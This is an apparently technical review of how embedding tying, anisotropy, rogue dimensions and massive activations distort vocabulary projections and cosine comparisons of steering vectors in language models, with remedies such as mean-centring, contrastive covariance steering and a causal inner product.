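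‖w_s‖ cos θ > ‖w_t‖

where θ is the angle between the two rows.

Arora reported in an online comment that applying GPT-2's output step to its embeddings nearly always returns the input token. In GPT-Neo, the same procedure always returns the token with the longest embedding row, because all the rows share a large common component. A comment on the post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* puts the average cosine similarity between rows at 0.960 in GPT-Neo 125M and 0.225 in GPT-2 Small. At 0.960, another token is returned if its row is about 4% longer than the input token's, while at 0.225 its row would have to be more than four times as long. The rows of untied models may point in less similar directions, since Machina and Mercer found that Pythia's vectors are more varied in direction than those of tied models.

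In an untied model, the input token has no such head start, because its input and output vectors are nearly at right angles.

How long the input token's echo lasts varies by model and by token. In the GPT-2 examples in *interpreting GPT*, the input token is almost never the logit lens's top token after the first layer, although it often still ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257. The rare word "plasma" was preserved much better. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token is often the input token in more than half the layers. Both models tie their embeddings, but the paper doesn't test whether tying is the cause.

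The echo can get into a steering vector through the prompts. Suppose a researcher averages activations over every word of two sets of prompts, and one set mentions bombs more often. The difference in means will contain some of the embedding for "bomb", and in a tied model the projection may list "bomb" even if the vector's main effect is to make the model refuse. Arditi and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by computing the refusal direction at template tokens after the instruction. Both sets of prompts have the same token at each of these positions, so its embedding cancels in the subtraction, although attention can still bring in traces of earlier words.

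The echo may also help explain another of Lopardo and colleagues' results. They trained tuned lenses and measured how far each layer's predictions were from the model's final ones. At the input layer, the gap was larger in the tied model of each pair. It was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo and 7.0 in the untied one, about 17 in GPT-Neo and 7 in Pythia, and 25 in Qwen3-4B and 12 in Qwen3-8B. They conclude that the early layers of tied models have to work with vectors suited to a different purpose, but caution that later layers may compensate. Differences in data and size matter more here, because this result compares models directly.

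Some of the gap may also come from unfinished lens training. Qwen3's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so a lens that gave them all equal probability would be at most about 17 bits off. An error of 25 bits means the lens strongly favored the wrong tokens. In the original tuned lens paper, each correction starts out making no change, and a tied model's uncorrected input layer tends to predict the token it has just read. If Lopardo and colleagues started the same way, training had to change their tied lenses more in the same number of steps.

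### Writing a token's row into the stream

Adding a token's row to the residual stream as a steering vector can have different effects at different depths. Suppose a tied model has two dimensions, and its rows for "Barack" and "Obama" are (2, 0) and (1, 2). If we ignore normalisation, adding (2, 0) after the last layer raises the logit of "Barack" by 4 and that of "Obama" by 2, as the projection predicts.

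If we instead add the same vector before the first layer, it looks like the input "Barack", so the later layers may add what usually follows, say (−1, 2). The total change at the end is then (1, 2), which raises "Obama" by 5 and "Barack" by only 2. The vector's word list is the same in both cases. In an untied model, the output row for "Barack" looks little like the word's input vector, so an early layer would be less likely to treat that row as the input "Barack".

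Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested output rows as steering vectors at several depths. They asked models to handle a request by naming one of 15 software tools, then tried to switch the choice by adding a vector at the last prompt token. One vector was the difference in means between example requests for the original and new tools. Another was the output row for the first token of the new tool's name, scaled to the same length. The table gives the percentage of 100 tool pairs in which the model switched to the new tool.

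| Model | Vector | About two thirds through | About four fifths through | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (tied) | difference in means | 41 | 45 | 44 |
| | output row | 10 | 54 | 66 |
| Qwen3 4B (tied) | difference in means | 46 | 59 | 67 |
| | output row | 0 | 10 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (untied) | difference in means | 26 | 44 | 53 |
| | output row | 2 | 50 | 68 |

The output row works well at the last layer and poorly at earlier layers, whether or not the model ties its embeddings. Halfway through the model or earlier, it switched at most 1% of pairs. Wu and colleagues counted only switches to the target tool, so we can't tell from these results whether using the row at an early layer made the model treat the token as input. The difference in means also did nothing at the earliest layer they tested, so the output row's failure there is weak evidence about output rows in particular.

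They also measured the cosine similarity between their steering vectors and the difference between the two tools' output rows. It averaged 0.12 in Gemma, 0.18 in Llama and 0.24 in Qwen, against about 0.013 for random directions. Llama, the only untied model, falls between the two tied ones, whereas a large effect of tying might be expected to set it apart. But with only three models, which also differ in family and size, a real effect could easily go undetected.

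Nobody appears to have compared the word lists that steering vectors produce in matched tied and untied models. There is fairly good evidence that tying shapes the token matrix, but its effect on steering vectors is only inferred from that. The two OLMo-1B models would allow a direct test, although their training data differ. A researcher could build vectors from the same prompts in both models, project them at each layer, and count how many of the top words came from the prompts and how many became more likely when the vector was added.

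## What are anisotropy and rogue dimensions, and how do they distort comparisons?

Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two directions, for instance to find the token vector closest to a steering vector. In many language models, activations from two unrelated words have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so a score that high doesn't necessarily mean a close match. Sometimes a single coordinate out of hundreds causes the high score, and that coordinate can also determine the order of words ranked by cosine similarity.

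### Anisotropy measures a shared offset

A set of vectors is isotropic if its vectors are spread evenly over all directions, and anisotropic if they favour some. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen words, which would be about 0 for an isotropic set. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and rose to almost 1 at the last layer, so that layer's vectors all lie in a narrow cone.

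Any other cosine has to be compared with this baseline, the average cosine between random words. Suppose a word's activations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. In an isotropic space, that would mean the activations are nearly identical. But if random words average 0.99, as in Ethayarajh's example, the word's activations are less alike than those of random words.

The average has a simple meaning. Scale every vector to length one and call the mean of the scaled vectors m. For pairs drawn independently,

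average cosine = m · m = ‖m‖²

This measure of anisotropy depends only on the offset the vectors share, not on how they vary around it. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) contrasts it with IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is spread across dimensions.

Two models can have the same average cosine but need very different numbers of directions to capture most of their variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report an average cosine of 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. Capturing 98% of the variance takes 3,477 directions in OPT-6.7B but only two in Qwen3-8B.

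### Splitting a cosine into coordinates

A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so we can calculate how much each one adds:

contribution of coordinate i = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) used this split to test whether anisotropy is spread across the whole space or concentrated in a few coordinates. They ran four 768-dimensional transformers on Wikipedia text and averaged the contributions over 500,000 random token pairs. The table shows each model's most anisotropic layer.

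| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13%. Timkey and van Schijndel call the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Removing the top five coordinates lowered the average cosine to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model.

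A coordinate that was large but constant would raise all the cosines without changing which pairs look most alike, so the researchers also compared each pair's cosine before and after removing the top coordinates. In BERT's layer 11, the cosines computed after removing one of the 768 coordinates explained only 5% of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after removing one coordinate and 23% after removing three. Rogue dimensions therefore change the ranking of pairs as well as the average cosine.

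Rogue dimensions' contribution to similarity scores has little to do with meaning. Their values depend heavily on whether a token is the first in the text or a full stop, so two tokens can look similar because of position or punctuation.

Timkey and van Schijndel corrected for this by standardising, or subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then compared the resulting cosines with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising improved the match at every layer except BERT's early ones. Late layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, did about as well as middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone usually helped too, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary a lot from token to token.

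These results are from 2021, and the models are small by current standards. They also concern similarity between words, so they don't show that standardising a steering vector would improve its word list.

### From cosines to word lists

One large coordinate is enough to produce both problems. Take two vectors with 1,000 coordinates each. In both, 999 coordinates are +1 or −1 at random, independently of the other vector, and the last one is 100. The squared length of each vector is 999 + 10,000 = 10,999. The large coordinate adds 10,000 to the dot product, and the others nearly cancel, typically adding or subtracting about 32. The cosine is therefore

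10,000 / 10,999 ≈ 0.91

Without the large coordinate it would be about 0, which is the right answer for two vectors with nothing else in common.

Suppose the entries of W_U are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The large coordinate then typically moves a token's score up or down by 100 × 0.02 = 2, while the other 999 together move it by √999 × 0.02 ≈ 0.6. As a result, the tokens at the top of the list are mostly those with a large entry for that coordinate. The second vector gives nearly the same list, because the two vectors' scores correlate at about 0.91 across the vocabulary, which is also their cosine. A reader could easily conclude that the two vectors represent the same concept.

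The final normalisation can prevent this only through its learned gains. If the gain on the large coordinate is a tenth of the gain on the others, the coordinate moves scores by only 0.2. It stops outweighing the rest once its relative gain falls below about 0.32. Gains can also worsen the problem. *BERT Busters* (2021) attributes the outlier dimensions of BERT-type models to unusually large gains and biases at the same coordinate throughout the model.

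Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosines had almost no effect on the predictions, probably because their entries in W_U are close to zero or nearly the same for every token. Rogue dimensions at those layers should therefore distort cosines much more than they distort word lists.

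To check whether one coordinate dominates the word list for any direction d, we can multiply the size of d's value in each coordinate by the learned gain and by the standard deviation of W_U's entries for that coordinate across the vocabulary. If one product is much larger than the rest, the word list mostly reflects that coordinate. Setting that coordinate of d to zero and projecting again shows which words depend on it.

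### Massive activations

A rogue dimension is a coordinate that dominates comparisons across many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single enormous value at one coordinate and one token position. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines a massive activation as a value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size in its layer.

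In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer were massive activations, meaning values far larger than the rest. The largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. All four were at coordinates 1415 and 2533, at either the first token or the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token. Some models, including Mistral-7B, also have them at common words such as "and" and "of".

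These values hardly depend on the input, but the model needs them. When Sun and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm, and replacing the massive activations with their averages left accuracy at 69%. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases. The activations draw the model's attention to the tokens that carry them, which adds a nearly constant term to the output of its attention layers.

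Unlike a common offset, a massive activation is absent from most token positions. Subtracting an average removes a common offset, but it can spread a massive activation to positions that didn't have it. Suppose a coordinate is 2,500 at the first of 100 tokens and 0 at the rest, so its average is 25. After subtraction, it is 2,475 at the first token and −25 at the other 99. In LLaMA2-7B, a magnitude of 25 is more than a hundred times the typical value. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this, though in some models certain punctuation marks and common words must be left out too. Whether massive activations cancel in a steering vector depends on whether both sets of prompts have them at the positions used.

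Massive activations also differ from outlier features, which are coordinates with fairly large values at many tokens. Using an existing definition, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of them at the coordinates with massive activations.

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear abruptly at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then shrink. Baroni and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the first token's vector suddenly becomes very long at an early layer and shrinks in the last layers. A logit lens applied to a middle layer therefore includes large values that the model would mostly remove before computing its output.

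How much rogue dimensions affect the word lists depends again on W_U. Cancedda's large first-token vector in Llama 2 13B lay almost entirely in directions that have little effect on W_U's output. Sun and colleagues found massive activations at the same token in the same model. The two seem likely to be the same thing. If so, the massive activations would distort cosines badly but word lists only slightly.

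### The dispute over causes

One explanation for anisotropy is that training pushes the vectors of rare tokens in a shared direction, which moves a model's vectors away from the origin together. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether this could fully explain anisotropy by measuring models that work with characters or bytes, where rare tokens should matter much less. All of these models, and most of the speech and image transformers they tested, were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Most convolutional image networks, which don't use self-attention in the same way, were close to isotropic.

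Godey and colleagues propose that anisotropy helps attention to focus. Attention compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others to decide which positions to use. When they added the same offset to all the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, its attention became more concentrated on a few positions. In saved checkpoints from BERT's training, the average query and key drifted along a shared line as attention sharpened. This shows that the drift and the sharpening happen together, but not that the need for sharp attention causes the offset.

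Calling anisotropy inherent to transformers is too strong. One of the image transformers that Godey and colleagues compared, MiT, was isotropic. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the larger Pythia language models are isotropic too, and that training adjusts their final LayerNorm to make them so. Self-attention therefore doesn't force a model's final vectors into a cone. The finding may not extend to the layers where people usually steer, because the final LayerNorm could remove an offset present in every earlier layer.

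Token frequency has better support as an explanation of outlier dimensions. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that in BERT and RoBERTa the values in these dimensions correlate with how common the token was in the training data. To test for causation, they trained three copies of a smaller BERT from the same starting point and measured accuracy on a reasoning task with and without each outlier dimension.

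| Training text | Full accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Many common tokens replaced with rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

Making token frequencies more even nearly removed the effect, but it also made the model worse overall, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could account for part of the change. The second row is harder to explain by frequency alone, since the separator is one of the most common tokens, yet having fewer separators made the outlier more important. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one.

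The two sides are partly explaining different things. Puccetti and colleagues found no outlier dimensions in the speech model wav2vec, yet Godey and colleagues found it anisotropic in every layer, so a cause of one phenomenon needn't be a cause of the other. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) combine elements of both accounts. They argue that uneven token frequencies hide some of the curved structure in a model's vectors, while training strengthens a few directions that are already prominent. In support, they found that directions taken from a model's activations received an unusually large share of its training updates.

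### An attempt to design massive activations out

Researchers also disagree about whether massive activations serve a purpose or are a side effect of the transformer's design. One suspected cause is that the residual stream is both a workspace for the layers and the place that holds the answer the unembedding reads. A few huge values might therefore serve as stable storage that later layers won't overwrite.

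Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested this by splitting the stream into a scratch channel and a protected channel. Layers can write to and erase from the scratch channel but can only add to the protected one. By the end of training, the unembedding reads only the protected channel. If the double role caused massive activations, the protected channel should have none.

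Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters and compared them with standard models that predicted text about equally well. The table gives the results for the larger size. "QK normalisation" rescales the queries and keys in attention, and earlier work had found that this reduces massive activations. The "sparse" model had a stronger penalty for adding to the protected channel.

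| Model | Largest coordinate relative to the median one | Its size at the first token relative to all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard with QK normalisation | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected channel | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected channel, sparse | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The protected channel still developed an outlier. It was smaller than the standard model's but more concentrated on the first token, and the stronger penalty concentrated it further. The 160M model gave a similar result. Vemula concludes that models rebuild massive activations in whatever channel they decode from, probably because the models need these activations.

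The evidence for rebuilding is weaker than it looks, because the model may simply have copied the outlier from the scratch channel. The protected channel gets its contents from the scratch channel through a learned map that starts as an exact copy, and the outlier was at the same coordinate in both. In the standard 290M model, the outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it resembled a rogue dimension more than the massive activations that Sun and colleagues described. Vemula also trained only one model per setting. The experiment does show that giving the unembedding its own channel isn't enough to keep outliers out of that channel, although in these models they faded towards the last layer.

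### Anisotropy in current models

Recent open models are often more anisotropic than the ones Timkey and van Schijndel studied. Holmström and colleagues measured 21 models from five families, each at the layer where its representations appeared most shared across languages, and found average cosine similarities from 0.86 to 0.99. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance.

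At the layers where those two directions dominated, a classifier given only them identified a text's language no better than chance, while one given everything else was right 96% to 99% of the time. Yet Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the best of the five families at applying skills learned in English to other languages. Anisotropy therefore doesn't seem to harm the model, but it does make the results of methods that use only the highest-variance directions misleading.

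Small differences in anisotropy can matter when the average cosine is close to 1. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses cosines to compare how 12 models arrange emotions relative to each other. The average cosine was 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B and 0.982 in the version trained to follow instructions, which leaves about six times as much room for differences in the second version. The base version's arrangement correlated at 0.17 to 0.25 with those of the other models, while the instruction-trained version's correlated at 0.53 to 0.63 with all but the base version's. The paper treats the base version's low scores as a measurement failure, which is plausible, but instruction training could also have changed how the model represents emotions.

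*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tests this more directly on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In GPT-2, a single coordinate held 41% of the variance, and random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, removing the ten highest-variance directions raised the correlation between cosines and the correct similarity labels from 0.32 to 0.42. Before the removal, measures that limit the influence of large coordinates, such as comparing the rank order of the coordinates, had done better than cosine. Removing the ten directions erased 87% of that advantage, while removing ten random directions erased 10%, so the effect didn't come merely from using fewer dimensions. In the other ten models, removing the top ten directions made cosines slightly worse because those directions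 carried useful information.

Subtracting the average vector can produce a misleading improvement. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) prompted Mistral-7B with descriptions of demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, and tested whether groups with similar vectors also gave similar answers in real surveys. The vectors shared a large offset: their average was about 95% as long as a typical vector. Subtracting this average raised the correlation between vector similarity and survey similarity from 0.185 to 0.301 when all the groups were pooled.

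But the groups came in types, such as age with party or race with religion, and centring lowered the correlation within each of the three types that Robbani checked. It had improved the pooled correlation by changing how distances in one type compared with distances in another, without making comparisons within a type more accurate. Robbani therefore rejected the correction.

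## Do subtraction, centring or a different inner product remove the distortion?

Centring changed Robbani's results because all activations contain the model's shared offset. Most steering vectors don't contain it, because subtracting one average activation from another removes whatever the two have in common. Centring therefore doesn't help with these vectors, and their remaining distortions need other remedies.

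### What the subtraction cancels

Write each activation as h = b + s, where b is the offset that all activations share and s is the rest. Then

mean of A − mean of B = (b + s_A) − (b + s_B) = s_A − s_B

where s_A and s_B are the averages of s over the two sets of prompts. However large b is, it has no effect on the result. If we first centre the activations by subtracting some vector c from each one, c appears in both averages and cancels in the same way. The steering vector, its word list and its cosine similarity with other steering vectors all stay the same.

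Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, point this out for three models that generate both text and images. The table gives the average cosine similarity of random pairs of middle-layer activations. For the centred figures, Zeng and colleagues scaled each activation to length one and then subtracted the midpoint between the text and image averages.

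| Pair | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two text activations | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Two text activations, centred | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Two image activations | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Two image activations, centred | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| One of each | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| One of each, centred | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.08 |

For each of eight concepts, they also made one steering vector from pairs of sentences and another from pairs of images. In UniAR, the cosine between the two vectors was between −0.02 and 0.03 for size, depth and left–right position, close to what random directions give. The cosine between a text activation and an image activation averages 0.65 in the same layers, so subtraction had cancelled the offset they share. Anisotropy therefore can't explain the cosines of 0.47 for emotion and 0.60 for colour.

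Scaling activations to length one before averaging them changes the steering vector, because long activations then contribute less to the average.

### What the subtraction leaves in

Subtraction cancels an offset only if both sets have the same amount of it. Suppose a coordinate has a massive activation of 2,500 at the first token and 0 everywhere else, and a researcher averages over all the tokens in each prompt. If the prompts in set A have 20 tokens and those in set B have 25, the coordinate averages 125 in A and 100 in B. The steering vector then has a value of 25 in that coordinate, which reflects only prompt length. In LLaMA2-7B, where a typical value is about 0.2, that coordinate would dominate every cosine, and perhaps the word list too if W_U gives it weight.

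Zeng and colleagues avoid this distortion for text by using only the last token. Xenos and colleagues average over every token of a prompt, so their vectors avoid it only if prompts in the different classes have similar lengths or the average leaves out the first token.

Chance differences matter too, especially along directions in which activations vary a lot. If a coordinate has standard deviation σ and each set has n unrelated prompts, the difference between the two averages is typically off by

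σ √(2/n)

For σ = 50 and n = 100, the error is about 7. If the concept itself shifts a different coordinate by 1, the accidental part of the vector is about seven times as large as the real part. Reducing the error to 1 would take 5,000 prompts per set. Matched pairs need fewer prompts, because when two prompts differ in one word, as in "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", most of the variation is the same in both and cancels within the pair.

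Another remedy is to divide by the variance. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for the direction that best separates two sets relative to the spread within each, and its solution is

w = Σ⁻¹ (mean of A − mean of B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the sets, which records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. In the example, the accidental 7 becomes 7/2,500, or about 0.003. If the concept's coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, its value stays at 1.

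When activations vary equally in all directions, the linear discriminant analysis (LDA) direction and the difference in means are the same. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) derives more general conditions under which the two are strongly correlated, but real activations don't always meet these conditions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* scored how well each of the two directions separates positive from negative activations in a range of datasets, and found no statistically significant correlation between the two sets of scores.

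This doesn't make LDA a better way to steer. The same paper found that adding the difference in means to the negative activations lined them up with the positive ones, even along the classifier's own direction. On average this has to happen, because the addition moves the mean of the negative activations exactly onto the mean of the positive ones. Adding the LDA direction doesn't guarantee this. LDA is designed to find a direction that separates the two sets, and that direction may be a poor one for steering.

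### Mean-centring for a single set of prompts

Centring does help when a researcher has only one set of prompts. A collection of fantasy stories, for instance, has no obvious opposite to subtract. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, model each activation from such a set as

h = a f + b + noise

where f is the direction for what the texts have in common, a is its strength and b is the offset. The noise averages out over many texts, leaving a f + b. They then subtract the model's average activation on a sample of its training text, which approximates b. In effect this is a difference-in-means with ordinary text as the contrasting set, and they suggest that methods using an explicit opposite may already be doing the same thing implicitly.

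An offset can badly distort a projection. At layer 29 of the largest GPT-2, the uncentred averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all gave the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", the science fiction list included "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph".

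They tested steering in three ways:

- They had GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments while adding the average activation for a set of "loving" texts. Two classifiers rated the centred version as less toxic and more positive than the uncentred one. It also beat a vector made by subtracting "Hate" from "Love".
- They steered stories from one genre towards another, and words specific to the new genre became more frequent.
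- They made function vectors for six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly because of large gains on capitals and English-to-French translation.

The readable lists and the better steering are only loosely linked, since the lists came from a late layer of the largest GPT-2 and the story steering used layer 3 of the smallest. Centring didn't help at every layer of GPT-J, and Jorgensen and colleagues found no sign that it helped more at layers with more anisotropy. It should have if the offset were the whole problem. Their models are old, but the algebra applies to any model with a large offset.

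### Filtering out variation that other concepts share

Subtracting a better average doesn't remove a topic or style that happens to occur with the concept. Xenos and colleagues designed Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS) to remove such topics and styles. It needs examples of several concepts.

1. Average the activations for each concept, take the mean of those averages, and subtract it from every activation.
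2. For each concept, compute a scatter matrix S, which records how far its activations lie from that common centre in each direction.
3. For the target concept, compute S_target − r × (average S of the other concepts), where r is a weight.
4. Keep the k directions in which this matrix is largest, and remove everything else from the target's average.

Suppose there are two unrelated coordinates and the target's average is (1.5, 1). The target's activations have a mean squared value of 4 on the first coordinate and 9 on the second, and the other concepts' activations have 1 and 25. With r = 1, the differences are 3 and −16. If k = 1, CCS keeps only the first coordinate, and the steering vector is (1.5, 0).

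A rogue dimension that varies a lot for every concept should be filtered out in the same way, though r = 1 may be too weak. With a variance of 2,500 and 100 examples, the target's estimated variance is typically off by about 350, so the filter could keep the rogue dimension. A larger r makes that less likely.

The filter worked in their test with data skewed towards one topic. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering towards many different concepts, CCS scored 0.543, compared with 0.306 for the unfiltered vector. CCS kept 88% of its balanced-data score, and its vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction. Deleting the topic direction outright scored 0.583, but that requires knowing the topics.

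CCS can filter out topic only because the other concepts' examples also vary by topic. If the target's examples were the only long ones, the length direction would add to S_target and little else, so CCS would keep it.

In the main comparison, CCS beat six other steering methods on all four benchmarks in each of three models. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. A language model scored the outputs on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, which rewards truthful and informative answers.

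| Method | TruthfulQA (0–100) | AxBench (0–2) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| CCS, k = 32 and r = 1 throughout | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| CCS, tuned for each concept | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Tuning gives CCS an advantage because the plain difference in means has no k or r to choose. But with k and r fixed, CCS still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Filtering the plain difference in means raised its AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36, so much of the gain comes from the filter, not just from subtracting a better average. Twenty-three human raters ranked five of the methods in the same order as the judge. An ordinary instruction still worked best on AxBench.

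Xenos and colleagues also projected the vectors onto the vocabulary. The table lists the top three tokens from each method for "surprise" in Gemma-2-9B. The last column is each method's average steering score over all seven emotions tested.

| Method | Top tokens for "surprise" | Average emotion score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | wow, trembling, prelude | 78.9 |
| RepE (main direction of the target's activations, measured from the contrasting set's average) | wow, prelude, trembling | 78.4 |
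| PCA (main directions of variation within the target's examples) | disappeared, murdered, washable | 77.5 |
| Angular Steering (rotates the activation in a plane) | MENAFN, tears, Tears | 27.2 |
| CCS | suddenly, shocking, unexpectedly | 89.4 |

All five lists come from the same model, layer and unembedding matrix, so the odd words in some of them can't be due to the matrix alone. Much of the improvement in the CCS list must come from the vector itself. However, Xenos and colleagues chose the two concepts they show as illustrations. Also, "murdered" and "washable" come from a method that steers emotions about as well as the difference in means does.

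### A different inner product

Another proposal is to change how we compare vectors, rather than the vectors themselves. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines which vectors count as long, similar or at right angles. The dot product is the usual choice, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that nothing in a model's training objective singles it out.

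A token's logit is h · w, where h is the final residual stream after normalisation and w is the token's output vector. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every w with Aw and every h with (Aᵀ)⁻¹h leaves every logit unchanged. But the cosine similarity between two output vectors, or between two steering vectors, can change to almost any value. Vocabulary projection is mostly unaffected because it multiplies a difference between activations by output vectors, so the two changes cancel there as well. Lists that rank tokens by cosine are affected, because they also depend on the length of each output vector.

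Park, Choe and Veitch distinguish a concept's reading direction from its steering direction. If "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and similar differences between output vectors all point along one direction g, then h · g shows how strongly the model favours the female word. They call this reading direction the unembedding representation. They call the steering direction, s, the embedding representation, although it applies to the final residual stream and not to W_E. Adding s should make the female word more likely without affecting any concept that can vary independently, such as capitalisation or language. This requires s · g to be positive and s · g′ to be zero for the reading direction g′ of every such concept.

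The two directions are usually different. To get from one to the other, Park, Choe and Veitch assume that if we pick a word from the vocabulary at random, knowing its value for one concept tells us nothing about its value for an independent one. The simplest rule consistent with this is

s = Cov⁻¹ g

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. The matching inner product, which they call the causal inner product, multiplies u and v as u · Cov⁻¹v. The theory leaves one free number per dimension, and they set all of these to one for lack of a principle for choosing them.

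In a two-dimensional example with four tokens, both "queen" minus "king" and "Queen" minus "King" equal (2, 0), so the reading direction for female is g = (2, 0). The covariance matrix has rows (5, 2) and (2, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −2) and (−2, 5). Multiplying g by the inverse gives the steering direction, s = (2, −4).

| Token | Output vector | Dot product with g | Causal inner product with g (= dot product with s) |
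|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | (3, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| King | (1, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| queen | (−1, −1) | −2 | 2 |
| king | (−3, −1) | −6 | −2 |

The dot product ranks "King" above "queen" on a list meant to show femaleness, because the direction for capitalisation lies partly along g. The causal inner product puts both female words at the top. Adding g to the final residual stream raises "King" by 8 relative to "king", but "queen" by only 4. Adding s raises "queen" by 4 relative to "king" and doesn't change the gap between "King" and "king".

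Whether a direction needs this correction depends on where it came from. A direction built from output vectors, like g, needs it, and so does a linear probe, a direction trained to detect a concept when multiplied with an activation. A difference between average activations is already on the steering side, so the ordinary projection W_U · d is the right one. Correcting it anyway can distort the word list. If we multiply s by the inverse covariance again, "queen" scores 14, "Queen" 6, "king" −6 and "King" −14, so the list mixes femaleness with lower case.

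### How much the evidence for it shows

Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, most of them grammatical, such as singular and plural. For 26 of them, word pairs left out when computing g lined up with g better than random pairs did. The direction from French to Spanish, computed only from output vectors, separated the model's activations on French and Spanish Wikipedia text. After "Long live the", adding the female steering direction changed the top token from "king" to "Queen" or "queen", and the gap between "King" and "king" hardly changed. Most pairs of unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles under the new inner product.

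*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online post, argues that the right angles show very little. Multiplying by the inverse covariance evens out the spread of the output vectors, and in a space with thousands of dimensions this makes almost any two directions nearly perpendicular. The post used Gemma-2B and the code from a follow-up paper on the causal inner product. Words for joy were scattered around zero on the sadness axis, where one would expect negative values. Made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same pattern, as did an untrained, random unembedding matrix.

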